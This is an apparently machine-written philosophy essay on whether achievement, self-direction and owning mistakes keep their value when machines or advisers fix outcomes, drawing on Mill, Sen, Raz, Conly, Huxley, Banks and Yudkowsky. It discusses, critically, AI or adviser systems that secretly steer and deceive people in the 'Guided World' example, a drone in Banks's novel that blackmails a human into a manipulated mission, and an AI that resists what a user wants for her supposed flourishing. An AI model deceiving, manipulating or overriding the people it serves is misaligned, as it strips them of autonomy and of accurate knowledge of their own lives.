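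Now suppose that she climbs the mountain to blow up the lift with the man inside. Bradford would still count this as an achievement. She considers denying value to achievements whose products are bad, but rejects this as too strict, because an elaborate practical joke would then be worthless as an achievement. According to von Kriegstein, her solution is that the effort remains good, the result remains bad, and their combination is a further bad thing. He replies that this still allows an evil achievement to be good overall, which she was trying to avoid. Hurka offers anyone troubled by such cases a weaker claim, that difficulty adds value only when the aim is good or neutral. This seems the better option, and it could be adjusted for the practical joke so that a mildly bad aim only reduces the value that difficulty adds.

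A hedonist may grant that the woman has achieved something but insist that this matters only because it satisfies her. Hobbies don't refute this, because people find them gratifying. To separate achievement from satisfaction, imagine that the woman bumps her head on the way down and comes to believe she took the lift, while the man dozed on the way up and believes he climbed. That evening he feels proud and she doesn't. If achievement mattered only for the satisfaction of having done it, he would now have all of its value and she would have none. Many people will think that she has something he lacks, and that his pride is a mistake. The hedonist can answer, as Crisp does with his early hunters, that people value accomplishment because it has usually brought benefits. The example can't rule that out, because everyone who judges it grew up in a world where effort is often rewarded.

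### The achievement gap

The lift leaves the woman free to do the whole climb herself, but Danaher and Nyholm are more concerned with machines that take over part of what a person does. They compare the "achievement gap" this can create with the "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and it is unclear whom to blame. In an achievement gap, something good happens and nobody has much claim to praise for it. They assess an achievement by the value of the output, the person's causal contribution, the effort and sacrifice her commitment required, and how voluntary it was. They argue that automation tends to weaken all of these except voluntariness.

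Suppose the woman follows instructions from an earpiece about where to put each foot and when to rest. Danaher and Nyholm call this order-following collaboration, and their example is an Amazon warehouse worker who walks a route that an algorithm has planned. The woman works as hard as before, so her climb still meets Bradford's difficulty condition. But she understands less of how her steps lead to the summit, so she is less competent, and on Hurka's model she no longer reaches the top through her own plan.

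She might instead plan the route and send a robot up. Danaher and Nyholm think that supervisors can claim more credit for the result, but not always. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, played moves that surprised its designers. Danaher and Nyholm think the designers weren't responsible for those moves. If the woman only oiled the lift, she would be like a touring musician's road crew, whose work is necessary but less valuable than the performance.

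Their paper opens with Sedol, who retired in 2019 because he felt he could no longer be at the top even as the best human player. But AlphaGo didn't play any of his moves for him, so his 18 world titles are as much his own achievements as they ever were. He lost only the chance to be the best player, human or machine. A machine can therefore discourage people from achieving things without weakening their claim to what they do achieve.

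Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes a weak claim, that automation may create some achievement gaps, from a strong one, that it may reduce opportunities for achievement at work overall. He disputes the strong claim, arguing that automation can also create opportunities for meaningful work. Whether the gains outweigh the losses is partly an empirical question, which the definition of achievement can't settle.

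Danaher and Nyholm suggest several remedies. Employers could give people more autonomy or chances to master new skills, or leave them creative parts of the job, such as carving designs on machine-made furniture. Workers could also take more pride in what a team achieves together. People could look for achievement outside work, in sport, art or family projects, though Danaher and Nyholm worry that machines may create achievement gaps there too. Suits's definition suggests a partial answer, because players can make a rule against using the machine. The woman can take out her earpiece and climb by her own judgement, but a doctor can't ignore a machine's advice if it would save her patient.

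## Arguments for making one's own choices and owning one's mistakes

A climber who takes out her earpiece and trusts her own judgement may pick the wrong gully and have to turn back. Bradford and Hurka can explain why reaching the top by her own route would have been good for her, but neither gives much reason to value the wrong turn itself. People who want others to run their own lives usually think they should be free to choose badly, and some also think that a person who has made a mistake should get to live with it and answer for it.

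### Mill on choosing a plan of life

The classic defence of choosing for oneself is the third chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill accepts that custom records what other people have learned, and that the young should be taught it. But he gives three reasons not to follow it automatically. The people who started the custom may have had narrow experience, or misinterpreted it. Their conclusions may be right for them but wrong for someone whose character or circumstances are unusual. And even if a custom suits someone perfectly, following it only because it is the custom involves no choice, so it gives them no practice in judging or desiring what is best, and Mill thinks these abilities, like muscles, improve only with use.

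Mill adds that a life has to fit the person living it. A man can't get boots that fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and Mill doubts that it is easier to fit him with a life. Society also gains from "experiments of living", because other people can copy the few that turn out to be improvements.

These are all claims about what choosing leads to, and the advisers in Guided World can answer most of them. They know each person's measurements better than she does. They presumably also know which ways of living work, although it isn't clear how they would discover new ones if nobody ever went against their advice. The argument about practice is harder for them to answer. A woman in Guided World makes many choices, but since they all turn out well, she can't tell the good ones from the bad. She is like an archer whose friend keeps moving the target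 to meet the arrow. The advisers could reply that she no longer needs good judgement, but that answers the argument only if judgement has no value beyond its usefulness.

Mill thinks that making one's own choices has value beyond the happiness it brings. He admits that someone might be "guided in some good path" without using his own judgement, but asks what such a person would be worth as a human being. He then imagines automatons in human form that build houses, fight battles, try cases and even say prayers, and thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them. This is a poor test of his view, since the automatons presumably enjoy nothing and a hedonist would regret the exchange too. Mill states the view more directly when he writes that, if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, his own way of laying out his life is best "because it is his own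 mode", not because it is best in itself.

Mill could be defending self-chosen plans of life because they tend to suit the people who make them. But he also complains that people rarely see any intrinsic worth in individual spontaneity, and the title of his chapter on individuality calls it one of the elements of well-being. He therefore seems to treat self-direction as part of welfare, though he doesn't say how much it adds.

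### Sen's two distinctions

In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), the economist Amartya Sen finds the same split between instrumental and intrinsic value among economists, and it doesn't follow their politics. He argues that Milton Friedman, in defending markets, and Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, in their socialist pricing models, valued freedom mainly for what it produces. James Buchanan, who favoured markets, and Karl Marx, who didn't, both valued it for its own sake.

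Under standard consumer theory, choice matters only as a means to getting what one prefers. Suppose a shopper can afford a hundred different baskets of goods and would pick one of them. If the other ninety-nine disappear, she is exactly as well off as before by this standard. She would also be as well off if an adviser who knew what she would pick delivered it to her. Sen points out that losing the other options reduces her freedom even though her purchase hasn't changed. Whether that loss makes her life worse and whether it makes society worse are separate questions.

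*Capabilities, freedom and human development*, in the Indian magazine Frontline, summarises two distinctions Sen uses to keep such questions apart. The first is between a person's well-being and her agency goals, which are all the goals she has reason to adopt, including ones that do nothing for her. The second is between what she achieves and what she is free to achieve. *Sen's Capability Approach*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells his best-known illustration, which compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. They may be equally malnourished, but only the person fasting could eat. She might be on hunger strike for her brother's release from prison, while the person starving might be caught in a famine.

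| | Well-being | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | How well her life is going. Both women are badly malnourished. | How far her goals come about. The striker's brother may go free, while the famine may defeat every goal the other woman has. |
| Freedom | How well she could live. The striker could eat tonight, and the other woman couldn't. | Which goals she is able to pursue. The striker can press her cause by refusing food, and the other woman has no food to refuse. |

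Someone who looked only at the top left cell would see no difference between the two women. Sen's 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, treat well-being and agency as two ways of seeing a person, neither of which can subsume the other. Sen can therefore prefer Self-run World even if its people have less well-being. But counting freedom too creates difficulties, such as his "liberal paradox", in which protecting individual choices can conflict with giving everyone what they prefer.

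"Agency" needs careful definition, because a person's goals can be achieved without her doing anything. If the advisers freed the brother while the striker was still writing her first demand, she would get what she wanted without having brought it about. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen distinguishes the success of a person's goals from success that she has played an active part in. Guided World does well at fulfilling people's goals but often badly at giving them an active part in that success.

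Sen doesn't measure freedom by counting options. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view that ridding a district of malaria makes its people freer, though it gives them no more options, and that a tenth brand of washing powder matters much less than a vote. A defender of Guided World could compare the repairs to malaria control, since nobody has reason to value a failed investment. But people do have reason to value managing their money well, and the repairs remove some of the point of doing so, because careful and careless investors get the same result.

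### Raz on autonomy and the good

Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that directing one's own life requires the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He illustrates the need for adequate options with a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to survive, and whose only choices are ones like whether to eat now or a little later. Raz also imagines a woman who shares a small island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her. Staying alive takes all her ingenuity and willpower, and she never gets to think about anything else, so she isn't autonomous either. Her case is a warning to admirers of Self-run World, because a life can be full of effort and hard decisions and still leave a person little choice about what to do with it.

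People in Guided World have the abilities and plenty of options, but they lack independence because the advisers secretly steer them towards jobs and friends. Raz thinks manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and distorts how she reaches her decisions.

Raz also claims that autonomy is valuable only when a person uses it to pursue the good. Someone who freely chooses a cruel or worthless life gains nothing from having chosen it, and Raz thinks that choosing it freely makes it worse. On this view, autonomy is closer to a condition on welfare than to an ingredient that improves any life. A government may therefore close off bad options, but Raz limits how it may do so, because prison, for example, takes away most of a person's other choices along with the bad one.

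This still leaves room for valuing mistakes, because people can make bad decisions in pursuit of good aims. A woman who lends money to a struggling cousin without checking his accounts has a decent aim but pursues it carelessly. On the most natural reading of Raz, she is still pursuing the good, so her autonomy can still have value.

Raz argues that people in modern societies need autonomy to prosper because so much around them, from marriage to careers, depends on individual choice. He allows that people could live well without autonomy in societies arranged differently. The advisers might say that Guided World is such a society, but they would then have to give up some of the deception, since its people think they are choosing.

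### What there is to be said for mistakes

David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) comes close to claiming that mistakes can make a life better. Velleman argues that how well a life goes isn't the sum of how well the person is doing at each moment, because the value of an event depends partly on its place in her story. He compares two lives that he supposes are equally good from day to day. In one, a person divorces after ten troubled years of marriage and immediately remarries happily. In the other, the same ten years lead to happiness in the same marriage as it matures. The person who divorced regards the bad decade as a dead loss, while the person who stayed regards it as the foundation of her happiness. Velleman is inclined to think that the life with the lasting marriage goes better.

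A desire theorist might say that this is only because she got what she wanted. Velleman therefore adds that throughout the bad years she wanted just as strongly to start again with someone else, though she never acted on it. Each ending now fulfils one old desire and frustrates the other, and he still prefers the ending that rewards her efforts. He also compares two people who suffer the same tragedy. One learns something from it, and the other later learns something equally valuable from an encyclopedia. If the value of a life were just the sum of its parts, the two lessons would make up for the tragedy equally well, but many people think it matters to learn from the tragedy itself.

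Velleman offers these judgements as plausible illustrations without committing himself to them. Richard Kraut, in a later chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, holds that the story of a life matters only where it affects what the person experiences. Both lives in each of Velleman's pairs also contain the misfortune. He doesn't compare a marriage that survived ten bad years with one that was happy throughout. So even if he is right, his argument supports making something of a mistake once it has happened, but doesn't show that it was good to have made it.

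Bernard Williams's essay *Moral Luck* (1976) describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Bystanders regret the death too, but the driver's regret is different because he killed the child, and he is likely to want to make amends. Williams calls this agent-regret. Other people will rightly try to persuade the driver that he is not to blame, but Williams remarks that they would feel some doubt about a driver who was too easily persuaded. If agent-regret is fitting after a blameless accident, it must be at least as fitting after a careless mistake. This does not suggest that it was good to have made the mistake, since even the blameless driver desperately wishes he had not hit the child.

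*A Right to Do Wrong* (Jeremy Waldron, 1981) argues that people can have a right to do things that have no value at all, so a right to make mistakes doesn't depend on there being value in making them. One of Waldron's examples is a man who wins a lottery, spends the money on racehorses and champagne, and refuses to give any to a desperately deserving charity. Waldron thinks the man may be acting wrongly and still be within his rights. The two are compatible because his right means only that other people mustn't stop him, and they can still criticize him. If rights covered only morally acceptable choices, they would give people very little control over the parts of life that matter most to them. Waldron is writing about moral wrongs, but his argument seems to extend easily to foolish decisions that mainly hurt the person who makes them.

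Mill's proviso about common sense leaves out people whom others think incapable of managing their own lives. Robert Perske wrote about these people in *The Dignity of Risk* (1972), the usual name for his article on the care of people with intellectual disabilities. He had seen services in Scandinavia that let them face ordinary dangers at work and in town, and he argued that overprotecting them insulted their dignity and stunted their growth. Only the point about growth is instrumental. A man who learns to take the bus alone has been treated as someone who can do it, even on the day he gets off at the wrong stop. Perske's argument supports a right to take risks without implying that getting lost is good for anyone.

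A trainer might secretly follow the man for his first week on the bus, ready to step in if he misses his stop. Most people would probably accept this as a stage in his training. It would be much harder to accept if the trainer planned to follow him for the rest of his life, which is roughly what the advisers do in Guided World.

### A mistake repaired in secret

A woman in Guided World puts most of the savings she shares with her husband into her cousin's restaurant without looking at the accounts. The restaurant is on a street where hardly anyone walks. Before she notices that anything is wrong, the advisers find a better cook and a steady supply of customers for the restaurant, and the investment pays out. She is pleased with the result and with herself. What has she lost?

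She hasn't lost money or happiness. She hasn't lost an achievement either, since the same decision would have failed in Self-run World. She has missed a lesson, but she may never need it, because the advisers will repair her next investment too.

Other losses are harder to dismiss. She now has a false belief about her own judgement and will rely on it in her next decision. So although the repair came after her decision, it interferes with her independence in Raz's sense. She can't tell her husband that she gambled with his money, and he can't forgive her or ask to see the accounts in future. Her later successes are affected too. Velleman compares a politician whose years of toil end in an election victory with one who wins the lottery and retires early. The victory rewards the toil, while the lottery win makes it unnecessary. If the woman studies her next investment carefully and it does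 well, she will think her care paid off, but the investment would have done well without it.

It is less clear that the advisers have violated her right to make mistakes. They let her invest and interfered only with the results. Waldron's argument is about being stopped from acting, so it doesn't obviously apply. Perske's does, because a person who can't lose isn't taking a risk, even if she believes she is.

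Suppose instead that the advisers tell her that evening what she did and how they fixed it. She now knows the truth about her judgement, and she can learn from it and confess to her husband. She still hasn't suffered the consequences. She is like a student whose parents pay his gambling debts and then show him the bill. She made the mistake and can answer for it, which is most of what it takes to own it, but she can't make amends, as Williams's driver wants to, because the advisers have already put everything right. They could tell her sooner and leave the repair to her, though with some loss of happiness. Otherwise they still decide how everything turns out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, makes a similar complaint about living alongside helpful superior minds.

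If she agreed beforehand as an adult, understood what the advisers would do and could leave whenever she liked, then the repairs carry out her own decision. She is like a saver who picks a bank because it insures deposits. It is hard to see how the advisers wrong her or make her less autonomous. But if she also agreed never to hear about particular repairs, she still can't tell which successes are hers. Her husband would have to have agreed too, because the savings were also his, and people born in Guided World have never agreed to the arrangement.

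If the advisers got everyone's agreement and reported every repair, people would get back nearly everything on this list except bearing the consequences. Anyone who still preferred Self-run World would have to explain why bearing the consequences is good.

### The case for preventing mistakes

Sarah Conly thinks people often shouldn't have to bear the consequences of their mistakes. In *Against Autonomy* (2013) she defends coercive paternalism, which means using the law to stop people from harming themselves. Mill himself would let an official hold back a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Conly argues that people are in this position much more often than Mill supposed. Psychologists have found that people discount the future, overrate their own chances and misjudge risks in predictable ways, and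 that knowing about these biases doesn't reliably cure them. A smoker who wants a long life has chosen a bad means to his own end, much like the man at the bridge.

She would therefore ban cigarettes, but she sets conditions on any such law. It must serve what people themselves want in the long run, not what the state thinks they should live for. It must also work and do more good than harm, and there must be no gentler measure that would work as well. She is less keen on "nudges", such as putting the salad where people will see it first, because many people will still choose badly and because nudges can be manipulative. She answers the objection that bans are insulting by saying that it isn't disrespectful to treat people according to their actual abilities. Legislators have the same biases as everyone else, but they can look at the evidence at a time when they aren't tempted to smoke.

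A person could accept Conly's case against cigarettes and still object to Guided World, because her laws are public and the advisers make their repairs in secret. But if the advisers worked openly, it isn't obvious which of her conditions they would fail. They might fail to serve what people want in the long run, if enough people wanted to run their own lives and would accept less happiness to do so.

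Her argument is strongest for mistakes that people don't recover from. The marriage in Velleman's example needed years to become the foundation of something. A nineteen-year-old boy who dies diving into shallow water has no later life in which to make sense of his mistake, and the people who say their worst mistakes made them who they are all survived them. Recovery also takes resources. If a woman loses her savings on a restaurant, she can come away wiser if her parents are wealthy, but may lose her home if they aren't. These cases are a reason not to let people make every mistake, but they don't count against letting people make smaller ones, and Self-run World was described as a place where hardly anyone is miserable.

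Many mistakes also harm other people. Mill defends the freedom to act on one's opinions only at one's own risk, and he allows society to interfere with acts that harm others without good cause. The patient whose vessel the surgeon cuts hasn't agreed to suffer so that the surgeon can learn. Mill gives no reason to leave that slip unrepaired, though there is a good reason to tell the surgeon about it, since she will operate again. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use Williams to defend Self-run World, because agent-regret matters most when a person has hurt someone else, and those are the mistakes that people have least right to make.

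A critic might go further and say that mistakes are worth having only for what they teach, so a safer way to learn the same thing would always be better. Trainee pilots crash in simulators, and nobody thinks they would be better off for crashing a real plane. The critic can also adapt Silverstein's argument about truth and say that people admire those who own their mistakes because such people have usually proved reliable, and that this admiration has continued after it stopped being useful.

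Answering for a mistake may have some value even when the mistake has nothing left to teach. A man of ninety, a few days from death, learns that he was wrong to accuse his brother of theft forty years ago. His brother is long dead, and the man will never accuse anyone again. It still seems better for him to admit the mistake, even if only to himself, than to shrug it off. But it would have been better still if he had never made the accusation, so the example doesn't show that making mistakes is valuable, or that he needed to suffer for this one. He could learn the truth in an open Guided World, so it is mainly the secret version that would deny him the chance to admit his mistake.

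### Paternalism in AI systems built to promote flourishing

The same dispute arises in the design of AI systems. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that developers should build systems that actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They ask when such a system might, for the sake of a user's longer-term flourishing, constrain, redirect or resist what she says she wants, and what should happen if its assessment of her good sharply contradicts her own. They also ask who has the standing to define flourishing, and who is owed accountability if the system fails or systematically disadvantages certain groups. They leave these questions open and say that purely technical answers won't settle them.

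Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", where a user authorises a system to help her act on her own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets or enforces those goals. Prior agreement makes a similar difference in the restaurant case. They also suggest judging a system by whether it helps a user finish a task while building the skills she needs to do it alone. A secret repair fails this test because it teaches her nothing. But a system can have the user's consent and still fail, since she might knowingly authorise it to do the work for her and leave her no more skilled than before.

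## Imagined societies in which everyone is looked after

Philosophers' examples, such as the restaurant investment, usually cover one decision. A novelist can show a whole way of life, including how people in a society that looks after them spend an ordinary day, whom they love and how they die. But the novelist also decides what goes wrong, so a novel in which contented citizens are shallow is not evidence that contentment makes people shallow.

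Stories also need trouble. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky (2009) tells people who want to write about better worlds that fiction can't do away with pain entirely, whatever the merits of doing so in reality. He also thinks that utopias and dystopias alike confirm the moral views their authors started with. Readers of such books mostly learn about themselves, particularly which features of a society they would mind.

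### Huxley's Controller and the Savage

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is set in a World State that grows its citizens in bottles and sorts them into castes. It limits the oxygen given to embryos of the lowest caste, the Epsilons, so that they will never be clever enough to resent their work. Recorded voices teach sleeping children to be glad of their caste, and adults who feel unhappy take a drug called soma. John, known as the Savage, grew up outside this system, on a reservation where he had a copy of Shakespeare. Late in the novel he argues with Mustapha Mond, one of the ten Controllers who rule the world.

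Mond argues that people now get what they want and never want what they can't get, and that this is possible only in a stable society. He admits that stability requires giving up great tragedy, which needs people whose passions can ruin them, and most science, since any discovery might disrupt it. Mond himself gave up a promising career in physics to become a Controller. To show how the alternatives turn out, he cites an experiment in which the Controllers settled Cyprus with 22,000 Alphas, the cleverest caste, and let them run the island. Everyone schemed to escape the dull jobs, and within six years they were fighting a civil war that killed 19,000 of them. Huxley invented this result, so it illustrates Mond's thinking but isn't evidence about whether clever people could agree to share the dull jobs.

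The Savage replies that he wants God, poetry, danger, freedom, goodness and sin rather than comfort. Mond tells him that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, and the Savage agrees. Mond then adds the right to grow old and ugly, to have cancer, to go hungry and to catch typhoid, and the Savage claims them all.

The Savage concedes too much, because poetry and freedom don't require typhoid. In a 1946 foreword, Huxley described a related fault in the book. He had offered the Savage only two alternatives, an insane life in the World State and a primitive one on the reservation, and he wrote that he would now add a community of exiles who made science serve people. A right to be unhappy also doesn't imply that unhappiness is good, just as the right of Waldron's lottery winner to spend his money doesn't imply that he spends it well. The Savage claims this right only for himself, not for anyone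 else's children.

Much of what repels readers about the World State has little to do with happiness. The state damages the Epsilons for other people's convenience, which would be just as unfair if they were miserable. Sleep-teaching is manipulation, so it takes away autonomy in Raz's sense whether or not the lessons make people happy. A hedonist could object that soma shortens the life of the Savage's mother.

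Mond's Violent Passion Surrogate comes closer to testing happiness itself. Once a month, it floods everyone's body with adrenalin and provides the bracing effects of fear and rage without any of the inconveniences, like a short stay in Nozick's tank. The Savage says that he likes the inconveniences, and this objection would still apply if the castes were abolished. A commenter on Alicorn's *Local Ordinances of Fun* (2012), a forum post about imagined utopias, didn't share it. He disliked how the lower castes were treated but thought the drugged, entertained and secure life of the Alphas and Betas sounded wonderful. He would turn down a real offer of such a life only because he couldn't be sure that it would work as advertised.

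### Banks's Culture

Iain M. Banks introduced the Culture in *Consider Phlebas* (1987) and wrote about it for the next twenty-five years. This civilisation resembles the society in *Brave New World* without the castes and sleep-teaching, and with safer, optional drugs. Minds, artificial intelligences far abler than any human, run its ships and cities. The human citizens neither have nor need money, and they usually live for about four hundred years in perfect health. They can choose how they look, release drugs from glands in their own brains, and leave the Culture if they dislike it.

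Banks defended the Culture in an essay, *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994). He writes that nobody there exploits anybody, because machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery, and that human work has become hard to tell apart from play. He doesn't think this makes life meaningless, since people make their own meanings whether they like it or not.

His novel *Look to Windward* (2000) contains a more specific reply. The composer Ziller asks a Mind whether it could write a symphony as good as his, and it says it could. The Mind compares him to a climber who struggles for days to reach a summit and finds people picnicking there who came by aircraft. The climber could have flown too, but he wanted the struggle. His case is like that of the woman beside the lift, and Bradford would agree that the aircraft does not diminish the climb.

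The comparison is less helpful to someone who wants to be useful, like the doctor on the mountain path. Banks recognises this in *Consider Phlebas*, where the one desire that the Culture can't satisfy from its own resources is "the urge not to feel useless". The Culture deals with this urge through an organisation called Contact, which sends people to study and improve less advanced civilisations.

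In *The Player of Games* (1988), Contact recruits Gurgeh, a bored champion of board games. A drone lures him into cheating and then blackmails him into visiting an empire where the winner of an enormous game becomes emperor. Gurgeh plays brilliantly, and his success helps bring down the empire. He learns only afterwards, and only in part, that Contact had planned this. He made every move himself, so the victory is his achievement by Bradford's definition, but he had very little autonomy in deciding to play.

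### Yudkowsky's objection to the Minds

Yudkowsky developed his objections to the Culture in a series of blog essays from December 2008 and January 2009. According to a forum page on the series, *Fun Theory*, its aim is to let people enjoy life once all their needs are easily met, without the dreariness of literary utopias. The word "fun" is misleading, because Yudkowsky does not mean only a feeling. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether two people in identical brain states could be having different amounts of fun, Yudkowsky said they could, for example if the girl one of them loves is a real person and the girl the other loves is a puppet with no feelings. Ord replied that this sounded like a non-hedonist theory of the good life.

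In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky says that the main problem with the Culture is the Minds, even if they never meddle. He asks readers whether they wouldn't prefer to keep the technology, wealth, freedom and long lives and remove only the Minds. He compares the Culture to C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where the lion Aslan musters the army and defeats the White Witch, so the four children hardly affect the outcome. He imagines an opponent objecting that nobody could have the technology without the Minds, and replies that the Minds are then a drawback people must accept to get it. That seems right, but a drawback can be well worth accepting, and the argument doesn't show how serious this one is.

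Yudkowsky doesn't think that Contact gives people a purpose, because a Mind could do any of their jobs better and faster. He also finds it odd for a society to justify itself by its good works, since it would have no justification once it ran out of victims to rescue. He concludes that either superior minds should stay out of human affairs or people need a different emotional make-up, so that they don't mind being unnecessary. He would like people now alive to grow gradually into Minds. A commenter pointed out that whoever grew fastest would soon overshadow everybody else, and Yudkowsky suggested that time could run more slowly for that person.

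Another essay in the series explains why he wants people to grow. According to a later summary, *Seq Rerun Living by Your Own Strength*, hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, whereas people now depend on tools that they don't understand and couldn't make. Civilisation currently needs people to specialise in this way. But a society with plenty to spare could accept being less efficient, and its people could develop their own strengths instead of relying on ever more devices. One reply to the summary was that our ancestors also divided their labour, among men, women, children and slaves, so they hardly lived by their own strength either.

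### Why fixed rules might be better than help

*Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) begins by explaining that courts follow earlier decisions, even when a later judge might know better, so that people can sign contracts and make plans knowing how the law will be applied. Yudkowsky wonders whether a powerful helper should show the same restraint. He worries that people who trust it completely may stop exerting themselves, as some heirs to trust funds do. He also worries that its help may be so thorough that people's choices no longer affect how things turn out.

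A helper might avoid the first danger by pretending to be unreliable. Yudkowsky rejects this because people can want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. He illustrates the second danger with an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, hands you $250 and leaves. On one view, you made 99.975% of the money yourself. On another, you made no difference to the total, because the AI would have given you the whole million if it had predicted that you would do nothing.

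If you would earn *e*, the first AI's policy leaves you with *e* or $1,000,000, whichever is larger. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do, which leaves you with $1,000,000 + *e*.

| What you would earn | Total if the AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives you a flat $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
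| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The flat gift is four thousand times as large as the $250, but on the second view it interferes less, because every dollar you earn still adds a dollar to your total. If the AI had given you the flat million only because it wanted you to end up with exactly $1,999,750, your work would again make no difference to the total.

This seems to make the value of help depend on what goes on inside the helper. A commenter suggested saying more simply that the value depends on what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. Another objected that you still decide a lot under the first policy, since you can either earn a fortune or live in idleness and be given one. So topping you up takes away your influence over how much you have, but not over how you get it. The advisers in Guided World go further by hiding whether you earned what you have or were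 given it.

Yudkowsky's solution is a world with better rules and no further intervention. The rules would be the same for everyone and simple enough to understand. He says people will pray to anything that resembles a god, but they don't ask gravity to make an exception for their aeroplane; they learn how gravity works and build aeroplanes that fly. In *31 Laws of Fun* he adds that mistakes should have proportionate penalties, so that someone who touches a hot stove gets a blister, but nobody spends the rest of their life in a wheelchair because they looked away for two seconds. Under such rules, the boy who dived into shallow water would have come up with a bruise.

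One commenter doubted that rules this helpful could be simple. Rules that prevented crippling injuries but allowed blisters might need so many exceptions that they would amount to a mind watching over people. Yudkowsky replied that only the rules have to be comprehensible, not the process that produced them. Another commenter supported him, saying they preferred fixed unemployment payments to an official who decides what each claimant deserves and what would be good for their character.

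### A taste, or a cost to other people

A commenter called Robin complained that Yudkowsky's essays were wish lists stating his own intuitions, which probably differ from most people's. Yudkowsky asked how else anyone could argue about what is worth having for its own sake, except by describing a case that brings out the preference. If that is the only kind of argument available, a reader who pictures the case clearly and doesn't share the preference has no reason to change their mind. Several readers didn't share it, including one who asked to be sent to the Culture and said that anyone who needs to be needed could live somewhere else. Another expected never to be the main character in history, so didn't care whether the main characters were Minds.

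Alicorn objects to imposing such tastes on everybody. She might like to make her own butter one day, but she is glad she doesn't have to do so whenever she wants scrambled eggs. She doesn't want to wait until her seventeenth century of life to play a flute because she has to whittle one first. If a superior mind could get her out of a difficulty and chose not to, she would resent the difficulty as she resented busywork at school. Whatever the designers of a world withhold is "somebody's fault", unlike most of what people lack at present.

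A reply to her post says that Yudkowsky meant his laws only as practice in noticing what is wrong with proposed utopias, not as rules for an AI to enforce. That answers her worry about the flute better than her worry about blame, because somebody would still have to choose the improved laws of nature. If they kept blisters so that people could learn from them, a badly burned child could fairly ask why she had to suffer for the sake of other people's self-reliance. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* pointed out that people can despair, and wanted to be able to leave such a world now and then for somewhere easier. Letting people leave would protect those who suffer most. But everyone else would know that they could leave too, and Yudkowsky thinks that a way around a challenge makes it feel less real even to people who never use it.

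Another difficulty is whether superior minds can leave people anything worth doing. Udell, in *David Udell's Shortform*, argues that machines could leave some unexplored mathematics or unresolved evil for humans, but that this would defeat the purpose, because someone who has to ask for a danger to stay in place isn't practising benevolence, and a discovery isn't pioneering if an AI has been careful not to spoil it. Hurka could reply that solving the problem is still a difficult achievement. But the solver can no longer claim to have found out something that nobody knew, or that anyone needed her to find out. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is largely about what purposes remain for people in that position.

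### Obsolescence as a catastrophe

A later essay on the same forum goes further than Yudkowsky, arguing that creating superintelligent agents would probably be an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become, even if the agents did exactly what people wanted. Its writer concedes that this would be one of the better kinds of catastrophe. But invention and scientific discovery would be permanently out of human reach, and the writer cares who makes discoveries, not just that they are made. The essay proposes building very capable systems with no aims of their own, so that they strengthen human thinking while people decide what to do with it.

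One reply asked why this is worse than living in a country, which is also far more capable than any of its citizens. The writer answered that they identify with other human beings and don't expect to identify with machines. So the objection is only partly about running one's own life. Most people have never made a scientific discovery. If machines made all future discoveries, these people would have as much say over their own affairs as before, but they would lose a share in what human beings achieve together.

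Another respondent proposed simulated worlds with their own laws of nature, where no superintelligence exists and people can make discoveries for themselves. Nobody inside would have to ask the machines to hold back, which answers part of Udell's complaint. But if the inhabitants don't know they are in a simulation, they have much the same false beliefs as the person in Nozick's tank, although their friends may be real. A third respondent shared the writer's opposition to powerful autonomous agents but doubted that anyone could prevent them, since a single laboratory could build one.

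### Changing one feature at a time

Yudkowsky's request to keep the Culture and remove the Minds suggests a way to read all these cases, which is to change only one feature and see whether the judgement survives. But removing the Minds changes two features at once, because they both help people and surpass them. Suppose that the Minds live in a distant galaxy, where they write better symphonies and prove deeper theorems than people do but never help anyone. A woman who still feels diminished by them dislikes being outclassed, which has little to do with agency, since she runs her life without them. Now suppose that her helpers are no cleverer than she is, but are numerous enough to correct all her mistakes. If she objects to that, she may well care about agency.

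Suppose one AI tops you up to a million dollars and gives you $250 because you are $250 short. Another gives everybody $250 whatever they earn. You do the same work and end up with the same million either way, and the only difference is that the first AI would have given you more if you had worked less. If you never find out which AI you dealt with, a hedonist has to say that it makes no difference to you. Anyone who prefers the second AI values the link between what they do and what they get, and can ask how much of the million they would give up for it.

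Some features are hard to separate from the others. Without conditioning, the Epsilons would refuse to do their work, so the reader has to make a second change and imagine machines doing it. A feature may also matter only in combination with others, as Parfit suggested about worthwhile activities and wanting to engage in them. And disgust can outlast its cause, so a reader who has imagined away the bottles and the castes may still feel uneasy about the World State's happiness. It may help to start from an ordinary town and add one thing at a time, perhaps free doctors, then excellent careers advice, then repairs that nobody hears about.

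Readers also tend to picture themselves in only one position in a society, without noticing. The commenter who liked the World State was thinking of Alphas and Betas, and people who admire danger and struggle usually picture themselves surviving. Readers could instead imagine being born Epsilons, or losing their savings on a restaurant in Self-run World with no wealthy parents to fall back on.

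## Purpose in a world that does not need human effort

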